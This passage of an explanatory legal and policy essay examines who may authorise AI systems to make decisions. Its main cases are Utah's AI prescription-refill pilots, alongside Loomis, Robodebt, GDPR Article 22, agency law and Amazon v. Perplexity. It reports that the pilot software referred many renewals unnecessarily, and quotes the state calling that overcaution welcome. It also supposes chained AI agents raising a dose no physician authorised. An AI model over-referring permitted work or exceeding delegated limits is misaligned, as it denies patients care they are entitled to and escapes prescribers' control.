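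Data could settle this part of the dispute, and the state invited the board to examine how often the software and the physicians agreed. Doctronic's best-known figure, a 99.2% match with physicians' treatment plans across 500 cases, is of limited help because, as Becker's Hospital Review noted, these were urgent-care cases that the company itself had reviewed. Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor with medical training, told KUER that flaws in how Doctronic collects data could harm patients and leave the state with poor evidence. He wanted the state to suspend the pilot and redesign it.

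The board's legal position on standing was weaker. A legislature that reserves refills for licensed practitioners can also authorise someone to waive that restriction, and Utah's did. The AI office can't grant a waiver alone; the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign. The current statute, as revised from May 6 by the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), requires the office to consult "relevant agencies" about an agreement's terms but does not mention licensing boards by name. The department told KUER that state law had not required it to consult the board. It also raised a procedural objection, warning that under the open-meetings law such letters could come only out of public meetings.

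But Utah could waive only its own rules. Aaron argued that the software counts as a medical device, which would bring it under federal law. The AI office's director, Zach Boyd, said that his office had taken care of the state's side and that the federal Food and Drug Administration would work out its own. Anyone checking who can allow AI prescribing in Utah therefore has to look at both the state and federal governments, and only the state has given a formal answer.

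Whether the state should have consulted the board is a separate question from whether it had to. Public Citizen argued that expertise in technology policy doesn't qualify an office to overrule physicians on medical practice. The board also had practical knowledge, and some of its members had doubts about particular drugs on the list. But a drawback of giving it a veto is that all 11 members who signed the letter have clinical qualifications, and cheap automated renewals could compete with their profession. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a board made up mostly of practising dentists had driven non-dentists out of the teeth-whitening business. The US Supreme Court held that such a board is not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

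The state kept the pilot but changed how it supervises prescribing. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Besides flecainide, the office dropped butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, from Doctronic's list. It also now requires 250 reviewed refills for each group of drugs before that group can advance. Nolla met the board before it was approved, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of its prescriptions, HealthDay reported. These changes let the board influence pilots but not stop them.

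Utah has mostly avoided asking whether the power to prescribe can be given to software. Its agreements do not license AI companies to practise medicine, and every refill goes out under a licensed physician's name, either because the physician approved it or because the software followed a protocol set by physicians. The prescriber is still legally a person, but in the later phases that person may not have seen the refill before the patient collects it.

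### Powers that belong to a public office

Judges and other officials have powers that citizens gave to their offices through a constitution or statute, along with rules for appointing and removing officeholders. One reason to keep such a power with the officeholder is that the public can then find out who decided and demand an explanation. Another is that many of these powers include discretion, which a legislature grants because it expects cases its rules don't cover. The objection is that officials can use discretion badly, and two judges may treat nearly identical defendants very differently.

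*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned how far a judge could rely on software in sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend by comparing them with data on other offenders. The judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

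Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He said he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the company kept its formula secret, and that the score described a group of people like him when he was entitled to an individual sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge but limited what judges may do with such scores. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely in the community. They must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. The court also required reports to include warnings for judges about the tool's weaknesses, including its secret formula and the lack of a completed study checking it on Wisconsin's population.

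So the judge keeps the power to sentence and may read the score. This rule is weak because a judge can be swayed by a score and still list other reasons. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The appeal court accepted this, and it is hard to see how Loomis could have disproved it.

Keeping software out of such decisions might harm the defendants it is supposed to protect. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York City judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's risk rankings. They estimated that following the rankings could have reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing pretrial failures such as missed court dates. This was a simulation, and bail depends on prediction much more than sentencing does, since a sentence also has to reflect what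 the offender deserves. But if the estimate is even half right, reserving bail decisions for unaided judges keeps many people in jail unnecessarily.

Ignoring COMPAS would probably sacrifice much less accuracy. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that it predicted reoffending correctly about 65% of the time, while untrained people recruited online were right about 63% of the time after reading a short description of each defendant. The accuracy lost by reserving a decision for people therefore depends on which system is excluded.

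### The right to be heard

Even if the law lets an official use software to decide, the person affected may have a right to put their case to someone first. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required New York to offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits without a prior hearing, after weighing what the person stood to lose, how much a hearing would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government.

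Under the *Mathews* test, a more accurate system weakens the claim to a hearing. Suppose hearings correct half of all mistakes. If an agency is wrong about one claimant in 20, it must hold 40 hearings, on average, to correct one mistake. If software is wrong about one claimant in 10,000, the agency must hold 20,000 hearings, and other claimants will wait longer.

Someone who values a hearing only because it prevents mistakes should accept this conclusion. Others, such as Susienka, think people have a right to an answer from someone who can understand what they stand to lose, however accurate the machine is. The two views may differ less in practice than they seem to, because an error rate is hardest to trust for claimants whose circumstances the form doesn't cover. A hearing after the automated decision may be good enough for a declined credit card, but a claimant who relies on payments for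 rent needs the hearing before they stop.

European law relies heavily on later human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

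Health data gets extra protection. In France, the imagined renewal service would need each patient's explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest, before it could use their medical records to decide on renewals without human involvement. A patient who had consented could still insist that a person review a refusal.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and leaving the final decision to someone else. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted her data, and argued that it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

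The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. It left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring, but expressed serious doubts about that law.

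In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court looked at the reasons the judge gave, while the European court looked at what usually happened after a low score. The European test is harder to evade, because a lender can always list other reasons but can't easily hide that it refuses nearly everyone below a certain number. It also applies to developers. If a company sold clinics a "safe to renew" score, and clinics turned away almost every patient who scored below 0.8, the company could be making automated decisions even if it never dealt with a patient.

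Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. A lender could then automate loan approvals without showing that automation was necessary. Member states' governments removed this change from their first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital-rights groups. The governments agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary of that position, lists no change to Article 22. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position in November, so the existing text remains in force.

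### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear, large-scale case of a government automating a decision it had no right to make. From 2015 to 2019 the government compared benefit recipients' reported earnings with their tax records and demanded repayment when the two didn't match. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records covered much longer periods, often a full year. The system averaged the total across those fortnights, assuming that the person had earned the same amount in each.

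Suppose a student worked for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each and then spent 13 fortnights on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The system would average her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when she earned nothing. It would then prompt her to explain the discrepancy. If she no longer had her payslips, she could be billed for money she didn't owe.

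The department could have answered the questions about delegation well, because its head had the power to recover overpayments and the statute allowed computer programs to make decisions. But nobody had the power to demand money without evidence of an overpayment in particular fortnights, and an average is not evidence of that. An official who demanded money after doing the same calculation by hand would also have acted unlawfully, so there was no lawful power to pass to the computer. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the plan did not fit the legislation.

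Averaging was also inaccurate, but even when it produced the right figure, as it could for a person with steady earnings, the department had no lawful basis for demanding money based on an average alone. The calculation was a simple division by 26, so the problem was not a lack of understanding of the system. The scheme also weakened the right to be heard, because people had to disprove debts that the government had not proved.

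In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt it had claimed from one recipient, Deanna Amato, was invalid. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaid or cancelled the debts and paid another A$112 million under the settlement. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

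## Writing the grant of authority

Robodebt failed because nobody had a lawful power to delegate to the computer. Someone who holds a power and may delegate it still has to decide how much to delegate and write that down. Software might miss unstated limits that a nurse would pick up, so a grant to an AI system has to be more explicit than a grant to a person. The table lists what the grant should cover, with terms that the imagined renewal service might use.

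| What the grant states | Possible term | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted acts | Renew an existing prescription at the same dose for up to 90 days | A vague task such as "manage her tablets" could include changing them |
| Excluded acts | No new drugs, dose changes or controlled substances | People argue afterward about whether a dose change counted as a renewal |
| Population | Adults in one state whose condition is stable | Good results in stable patients lead the service to accept unstable ones |
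| Stages | A physician approves the first 250 renewals in each drug group | The software starts acting alone on a set date, whatever the evidence |
| Triggers for referral to a human | A missing kidney result, a new side effect, or the patient's request | A doubtful case goes through as routine |
| Records | Inputs, output, software version and reviewer for every renewal | Nobody can reconstruct a mistake |
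| Expiry | 12 months | A trial becomes permanent because nobody ended it |
| Who can revoke it | The supervising physician or the regulator, at any hour | Whoever notices the danger has to find someone else to stop it |

Listing excluded acts is useful even if the system may do only what the grant permits, because descriptions of permitted acts leave some borderline cases unclear. Engineers can also turn a flat exclusion into a block that works whatever the model concludes.

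### The Doctronic agreement

Doctronic's contract covers most of these points. The full text is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, this is the final version, which the AI office, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed on October 23 and 24, 2025. The 12-month term began at signing, more than two months before the state announced the service, and ended in October 2026. According to the AI office, the contract does not renew automatically, and the office would have to make a new decision to continue it.

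The software may renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software then checks Surescripts, a US network that carries prescription records, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. Otherwise it asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.

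Much of that information depends on the patient's memory. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's electronic health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the record's advantages against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

The fixed drug list runs from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. A program can check a name against a list without medical judgement, so this limit is easy to enforce. But the list is imprecise, because it gives drugs and the conditions they treat without doses. It includes propranolol for high blood pressure, migraine, anxiety and tremor.

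The population is less well defined. The contract restricts the service to Utah residents but sets no minimum age or maximum number of patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires every agreement to specify the number of users, according to its *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*.

In exchange for these limits, the licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice or parts of the telehealth rules against Doctronic. The promise covers only the renewals described in the contract, and only while the company complies with the contract's terms. It does not cover the $39 video visits with physicians that Doctronic also sells.

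Each prescription must carry a clinician's name, and the division separately promises not to take action against that clinician if she relies on the software "solely by being the named prescriber" and does not deal directly with a patient or another health professional. A physician could lend her name to 10,000 refills without reading them and face no discipline. If a pharmacist called her about one of them and she answered, she would appear to lose the protection for that refill. The condition probably exists to hold physicians who treat patients to ordinary standards, but it gives more protection to a physician who ignores the refills than to one who answers questions about them.

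The AI office assures the public that the licensing standards for these professionals are unchanged. That may be true, but the division has given up its power to punish a named prescriber for this kind of breach. This weakens one reason for trusting licensed prescribers, which is that they could lose their licences. On the other hand, few physicians would put their names to the software's refills if they risked their licences each time.

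Injured people keep all their legal remedies. The contract preserves claims against Doctronic by patients, other members of the public, and every state body except the licensing division. Doctronic also indemnifies the AI office and the division against claims arising from its work. If a patient sued the AI office over the pilot and the office spent $200,000 defending itself, Doctronic would presumably owe the office that amount. Patients receive nothing under the indemnity, and it does not cover the named prescriber.

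A company's terms of use might still try to limit what patients can claim. The AI office says that participants may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure, but the signed Doctronic contract contains neither requirement.

Each month the company must report how many requests the software accepted and refused, how many of those a physician reviewed, and how often the physician and the software agreed. It must also pass on complaints and any bad outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", but it won't learn of many bad outcomes if it rarely follows up with patients. Doctronic promises to log every decision point for review, but the contract excuses it from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. A patient who wanted a copy of the log would have to rely on other laws, such as federal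 privacy rules.

Either the AI office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the relief stops as soon as notice arrives. The licensing division has no such right, even though it gave up its enforcement powers. The contract also has no plan for patients with a request in progress. A better grant would name who takes over if the service stops, because the imagined service handles about 270 renewals a day, and stopping it overnight could leave hundreds of people looking for another prescriber within days.

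### The review phases

Schedule B of the contract, which is Doctronic's own proposal, sets three phases of review. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. They then check a monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals.

Published accounts differ on the size of the first phase. *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, by the health-care law firm Hooper Lundy, gives it as the first 250 AI-generated renewals. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, puts it at 250 for each drug class. The signed contract set a single total of 250 patients. The AI office later changed the rule to count by drug class, which made Dinsmore's figure correct.

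The difference is large for less common drugs. If blood thinners made up 2% of requests, physicians would have seen about five blood-thinner renewals under the original rule before the software began sending them out on its own. The new rule raises that to 250. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, the total number of renewals that physicians check in advance rises to 2,250.

Schedule B lists what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but it sets no pass mark. The AI office must approve the move to the second phase, so it can hold the software back for a reason nobody foresaw. But the public can't tell in advance what result would stop the pilot. Later agreements have pass marks. Legion Health, a psychiatric-care company with its own renewal pilot, must exceed 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000, according to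 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

| Pilot | Physicians review before sending | Physicians review every case afterward | Continuing sample | Test for advancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No pass mark |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
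| Nolla Health | At least the first 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

### The Nolla agreement

*Meet Your New AI Doctor* (The Gold Report, 2026) dates Nolla Health's agreement to September 22, 2026. The agreement goes further than renewal, because the software must diagnose acne from photographs of the patient's face and choose a treatment that no clinician has already chosen for that patient. The range of treatments is much smaller, however. The software can choose from eight drugs, all applied to the skin, and may not prescribe pills, including the powerful acne drug isotretinoin.

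The agreement also has hard stops, conditions that must block the prescription or send the patient to a physician. They include being under 18, pregnancy, breastfeeding, severe acne and impaired organs. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. That would need new permission, however well the software does with adults.

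During the opening stage, two physicians must approve every prescription before it goes out. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* reported from the agreement that this stage lasts four weeks and covers at least 100 patients. Having both a minimum period and a minimum count makes sense because a popular app could sign up 100 patients in a weekend, before any of them had used the cream long enough to react to it.

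The pilot can advance only if the software's prescriptions match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and the software misses no hard stops. The AI office must also approve each reduction in review, according to Holland & Knight. August AI and Expect Fitness need that approval in writing, HealthDay reported. Nolla's software could therefore act alone from patient 101 at the earliest, and the state can delay that by withholding approval.

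A 95% agreement rate is less demanding than it sounds. It allows five disagreements in 100 patients, although the physicians may be wrong in some of them. Software can also score well without judgement if nearly every patient should get the same answer. Suppose physicians at a renewal service would correctly approve 96 of every 100 requests. Software that approved everything would agree with them 96% of the time and wrongly approve the other four. It would fail a requirement to miss no hard stops, provided those four patients' conditions were on the list.

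Authority can also shrink under Nolla's agreement. After a severe adverse event, the company must report to the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. Doctronic's agreement has no automatic reduction in authority. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the AI office can ask for a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate.

### Why a waiver is not a licence or an endorsement

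A licence makes it lawful for its holder to do something that the law otherwise forbids, whereas a waiver only stops the regulator from enforcing the prohibition. Doctronic's contract says, as a licence would, that the company "may" authorise renewals, but the promise behind those words binds only the licensing division. The contract is therefore a waiver, and a court hearing a malpractice claim would not have to accept it as evidence that the software had prescribed carefully.

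A company in Utah's programme also has less protection against losing its authority than a licensed physician does. US courts treat a professional licence as a form of property, so a state generally has to give a physician notice and a hearing before it takes hers away. The company has no property right in taking part in the programme. The statute, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-302. Regulatory mitigation agreements*, lets the state remove the company immediately for a violation.

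A physician shows competence in examinations and supervised training before getting a licence. Utah, by contrast, grants a waiver partly to find out whether the software is competent and whether the waived rule is still worth having. The waiver is therefore not proof of competence, because the pilot is meant to test that.

The same statute provides that participation is not an endorsement and that the state is not responsible for losses arising from it. Doctronic may not mention the agreement in its advertising without the AI office's written approval. The state does check some things beforehand, including whether the company has the technical skill and money to run the test and whether the likely benefits outweigh the risks. Patients can reasonably take some comfort from these checks, but it is easy to take too much. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, announced his product as "the first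 ever end-to-end AI doctor", and anyone who heard that along with the news of the state's approval might assume that Utah had examined the software as it examines doctors.

### Actual and apparent authority

Mistaken impressions about authority can have legal effects. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that courts often follow, distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act. Apparent authority exists when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone may act for the principal.

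Suppose a clinic has let a nurse renew blood-pressure tablets for years, and the local pharmacist knows this. On Monday the physician tells the nurse to stop but does not tell the pharmacist. If the nurse sends a renewal on Tuesday, the nurse has no actual authority, but the clinic probably can't disown the order, because it gave the pharmacist good reason to trust the nurse's renewals.

Under the *Restatement*, a computer program cannot be an agent. It is an instrument of whoever uses it, so its orders are the company's orders. The result for the pharmacist would often be the same. Suppose an old copy of Doctronic's software had sent out one more flecainide renewal under a physician's name after Utah took the drug off Doctronic's list. A pharmacist who had filled such orders before and had not heard about the change would have a strong case that the company was bound by this one. The company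 could not use the waiver as a defense against the state, because the waiver covers only drugs on the list.

A limit that exists only in the contract therefore has little effect at the pharmacy counter. Engineers have to build it into the software, and someone has to tell the pharmacists. Doctronic must mark its renewals as AI-generated and give pharmacists a direct way to reach its physicians. These requirements help with a suspicious order, but a pharmacist could still be unaware that the list has changed.

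An agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. A chatbot doesn't gain the power to double a patient's dose by telling her it has that power. But a clinic that puts the chatbot on its website under the heading "Manage your prescriptions" has helped make the claim believable.

### When one AI agent passes work to another

Doctronic's proposal describes its software as a multi-agent system, in which several AI programs divide the work. One might question the patient while another checks for drug interactions. The contract has no rule about which tasks one agent may assign to another. Its transfer clause only stops the company from transferring its relief to another business without the state's consent.

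The limits on an agent's authority can be lost or changed each time one agent hands a task to another. Suppose a physician authorises a lead agent to renew a tablet at its present dose. The lead agent asks a second agent to make sure the prescription is right. The second agent finds a guideline that recommends a higher dose and asks a third to place the corrected order. Each request is a plausible reading of the one before, but the last agent makes a change that the physician never authorised. If each handover independently preserved the physician's limits 99% of the time, five handovers would preserve them about 95% of the time. At the imagined service, about 4,900 renewals a year would go through with a limit missing or altered.

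In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing a task into parts, so the parties need clear roles and boundaries. They worry that in a long chain of delegation, each agent may pass instructions along without questioning them, leaving it unclear who is responsible for the result.

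They propose that an agent should pass on only the permissions that the smaller task needs. It could do this with a digital token that later agents can narrow but not widen. The renewal service's lead agent might have permission to read a patient's record and place an order, but give the interaction checker a token that only allows reading one medication list for ten minutes. The checker could not change the dose, whatever it concluded.

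Tokens can't prevent mistakes that fall within an agent's permissions, such as reporting that two drugs are safe together when they are not. For those, Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to check the work it hands out and vouch for it to the agent above. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down or stop and get fresh authority from a human. In practice a company would have to accept that liability.

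The law already has a similar rule for people. An agent may appoint a subagent only with the principal's permission, and then answers to the principal for what the subagent does. Applying this rule to AI agents would mean naming, at each handover, the company that answers for the next agent. That seems manageable when one company runs every agent, as at the imagined service. It would be much harder if the agents belonged to different companies and chose their partners as they went, and the checking would take time and money. *Intelligent AI Delegation* offers a framework for such systems but does not test how well it would work.

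### Entering someone else's service

A chain of delegation may also reach a service whose owner never agreed to it. A patient might tell an AI agent to log in to her pharmacy account and request a refill. She has permission to use the account, but the pharmacy may have banned AI agents from its website.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* raised this problem in online shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an agent that can act for users inside their Amazon accounts. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which forbids accessing computers without authorisation. According to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising.

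In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's site while Amazon's case against it continued, but the order never took effect because Perplexity appealed. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company had used Facebook members' accounts, with their permission, to gather their contacts in one place. The appeals court had held that the members' permission was no longer enough once Facebook told the company to stop. On this view, a site's owner can bar an agent even if a user has authorized it.

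The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed Chesney's decision on August 4, 2026. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal law or its California equivalent, because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) quotes the court's description of the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". The court did not have to decide whether a user can authorise an outsider to access a computer over its owner's objection, because it found that no outsider had done so.

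So under the hacking law, a user's permission is probably enough for an agent built like Perplexity's, but the ruling may not reach much further. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that no appeal court had decided the question before, and that this one answered it on the facts presented. One of those facts was that the information on the screen passed through the user's own device. A renewal service that stored patients' passwords and logged in from its own servers would look more like Power Ventures. The appeal also concerned an early order, and the case has gone back to the lower court.

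Although Amazon lost under the hacking law, a website's owner can still enforce its terms of use, for example by closing the account of a customer who sends in an agent. If the law treats the agent's visit as the user's own, the user may also bear some of the consequences. A patient who typed "renew my tablets" could break her pharmacy's rules without knowing that the agent would visit the pharmacy's website. A careful grant would therefore list the outside services the agent may enter, and the deployer would get those services' consent first.

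Permission to use an account covers only what the user could do there. A patient can let an agent read her refill history and request a refill, because she can do both herself. She can't authorise it to approve the refill, because only her prescriber can do that.

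## Justifying a system that is only partly understood

A careful grant limits what an AI system may do, but whoever signs it still needs some reason to think the system will do those things well. Organisations usually offer one or more of these:

- Measured outcomes: the system got good results when someone tested it.
- Explanation: someone can show how it reaches its answers.
- Process: it went through sound procedures, including review by outsiders.
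- Comparison: it does at least as well as the people who would otherwise decide.

A hospital can have any of these without the others. A renewal system might have an excellent test record that nobody can explain, or extensive written procedures and hardly any results.

### Whether anyone needs to know how it works

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors have never insisted on knowing how a treatment works before using it. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilizes mood in people with bipolar disorder. They prescribe both drugs because patients who take them do better.

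A convincing explanation can also mislead doctors. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that people with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and that flecainide (the drug Utah later took off Doctronic's list) and a related drug, encainide, suppressed those beats. So they prescribed both to prevent deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the drugs suppressed the extra beats but increased deaths. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

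London concludes that regulators should demand evidence that a system is accurate at a specific task, and should not prefer a less accurate system just because people can explain it. If the imagined renewal service replaced its opaque system, which makes 100 mistakes a year, with an explainable one that makes 250, it would gain explanations but make 150 more mistakes a year.

The comparison with drugs sets a high standard, though. Lithium is the same substance in every tablet, and researchers have tested it in trials that compared patients who took it with patients who did not. There is almost no comparable evidence for AI prescribing. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) mentions only one published prospective trial, in which software prescribed a drug for graft-versus-host disease, a complication of transplants, and physicians could veto each prescription. Anyone who defends an opaque renewal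 system by comparing it to lithium should also want trials of renewals.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite side in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow. Rudin contrasts this with the common practice of building an opaque model and then using a second program to explain its answers. The second program can't always match the model, because if it did, nobody would need the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which.

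Rudin also denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and number of arrests. Her example model predicts that someone will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, or have more than three past offences. These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret scoring tool in the *Loomis* case.

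Inspecting what a model has learned can reveal a danger that its test results don't show. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a model trained on hospital records that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals treated those patients more intensively. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of its most vulnerable patients.

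Later work has complicated both positions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York flat prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its answers but worse at noticing its big mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam agree with Rudin that explanations of individual answers are unreliable, but their conclusion that hospitals should rely on thorough testing is closer to London's.

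Rudin seems right wherever a simple model does the job equally well, since choosing the model that can be explained then sacrifices no performance. Nobody has a three-rule substitute for software that questions a patient in ordinary language, but a deployer can still use readable rules for parts of the work, such as checking that the dose has not changed. For the rest, London's argument holds only if someone has measured the outcomes.

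### Doctronic's results

Utah had little evidence about prescription renewals when its first pilot began. The only publication about Doctronic's technology was a paper by the company's own scientists, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In 500 telehealth consultations, the software's diagnoses matched the doctors' 80% of the time, and the company reported a 99.2% match on treatment plans. Neither figure measured how well the software handled renewals. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah should have demanded such data before the launch.

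In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician thought renewal was appropriate. Physicians judged 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

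At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests and refer the other 280. A first physician would accept about 655 of the recommended renewals and a second physician about 43 more, leaving about 22 that neither accepted. About 87 of the 280 referrals would be unnecessary. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI office was happy with this and wrote that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

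The figures are encouraging, but the physicians who reviewed the cases worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The 97% figure is also inflated, because only the disputed renewals got a second review. Suppose two physicians each independently accept 91% of renewals. Then 99% of renewals would have at least one physician's approval, but only 83% would have both. A fairer method would also have a second physician review some of the renewals that the first accepted.

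The physicians could also agree with the software when both were wrong, because they judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered. If it failed to ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the physician might make the same mistake as the software and approve a blood thinner. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites researchers who found no evidence in the public materials that the software can access laboratory results or doctors' notes.

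Utah's AI office also told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, according to the slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. So the software may already be near the highest score this kind of test allows. But a high score doesn't prove that the software's decisions are correct, because two physicians in a hurry can agree and both be wrong.

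In October, the broadcaster KUER published data that Doctronic had given the state. The company had received 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and its software had completed fewer than 600 of them, Nonalgorithmic reported. That is a much smaller share than 72%, though one figure may include requests that the other leaves out, such as those that patients abandoned.

In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the software over a safety concern. That is about 2.2% if physicians reviewed 600 renewals, or about 0.8% if they reviewed all of the roughly 1,670 that a 72% recommendation rate implies. At those rates, the imagined service would have between 800 and 2,200 such renewals a year, far more than the 100 mistakes assumed so far. Doctronic reported no adverse events, but its physicians checked every renewal in advance for at least the first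 seven months, so they deserve part of the credit.

Independent evaluation has been slow. In March 2026 *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reported that no independent evaluation was planned. The state later started one, and in October it announced a network of outside evaluators for its clinical pilots, according to Fox 13. But in November Nonalgorithmic wrote that the state was only then reviewing Doctronic's figures, with help from ten volunteer clinicians.

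The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence about whether the software misses important problems, wrongly refuses refills or serves some groups of patients worse than others. A count of matching decisions can't show differences between groups unless someone also records which groups the patients belong to.

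### How many cases are enough

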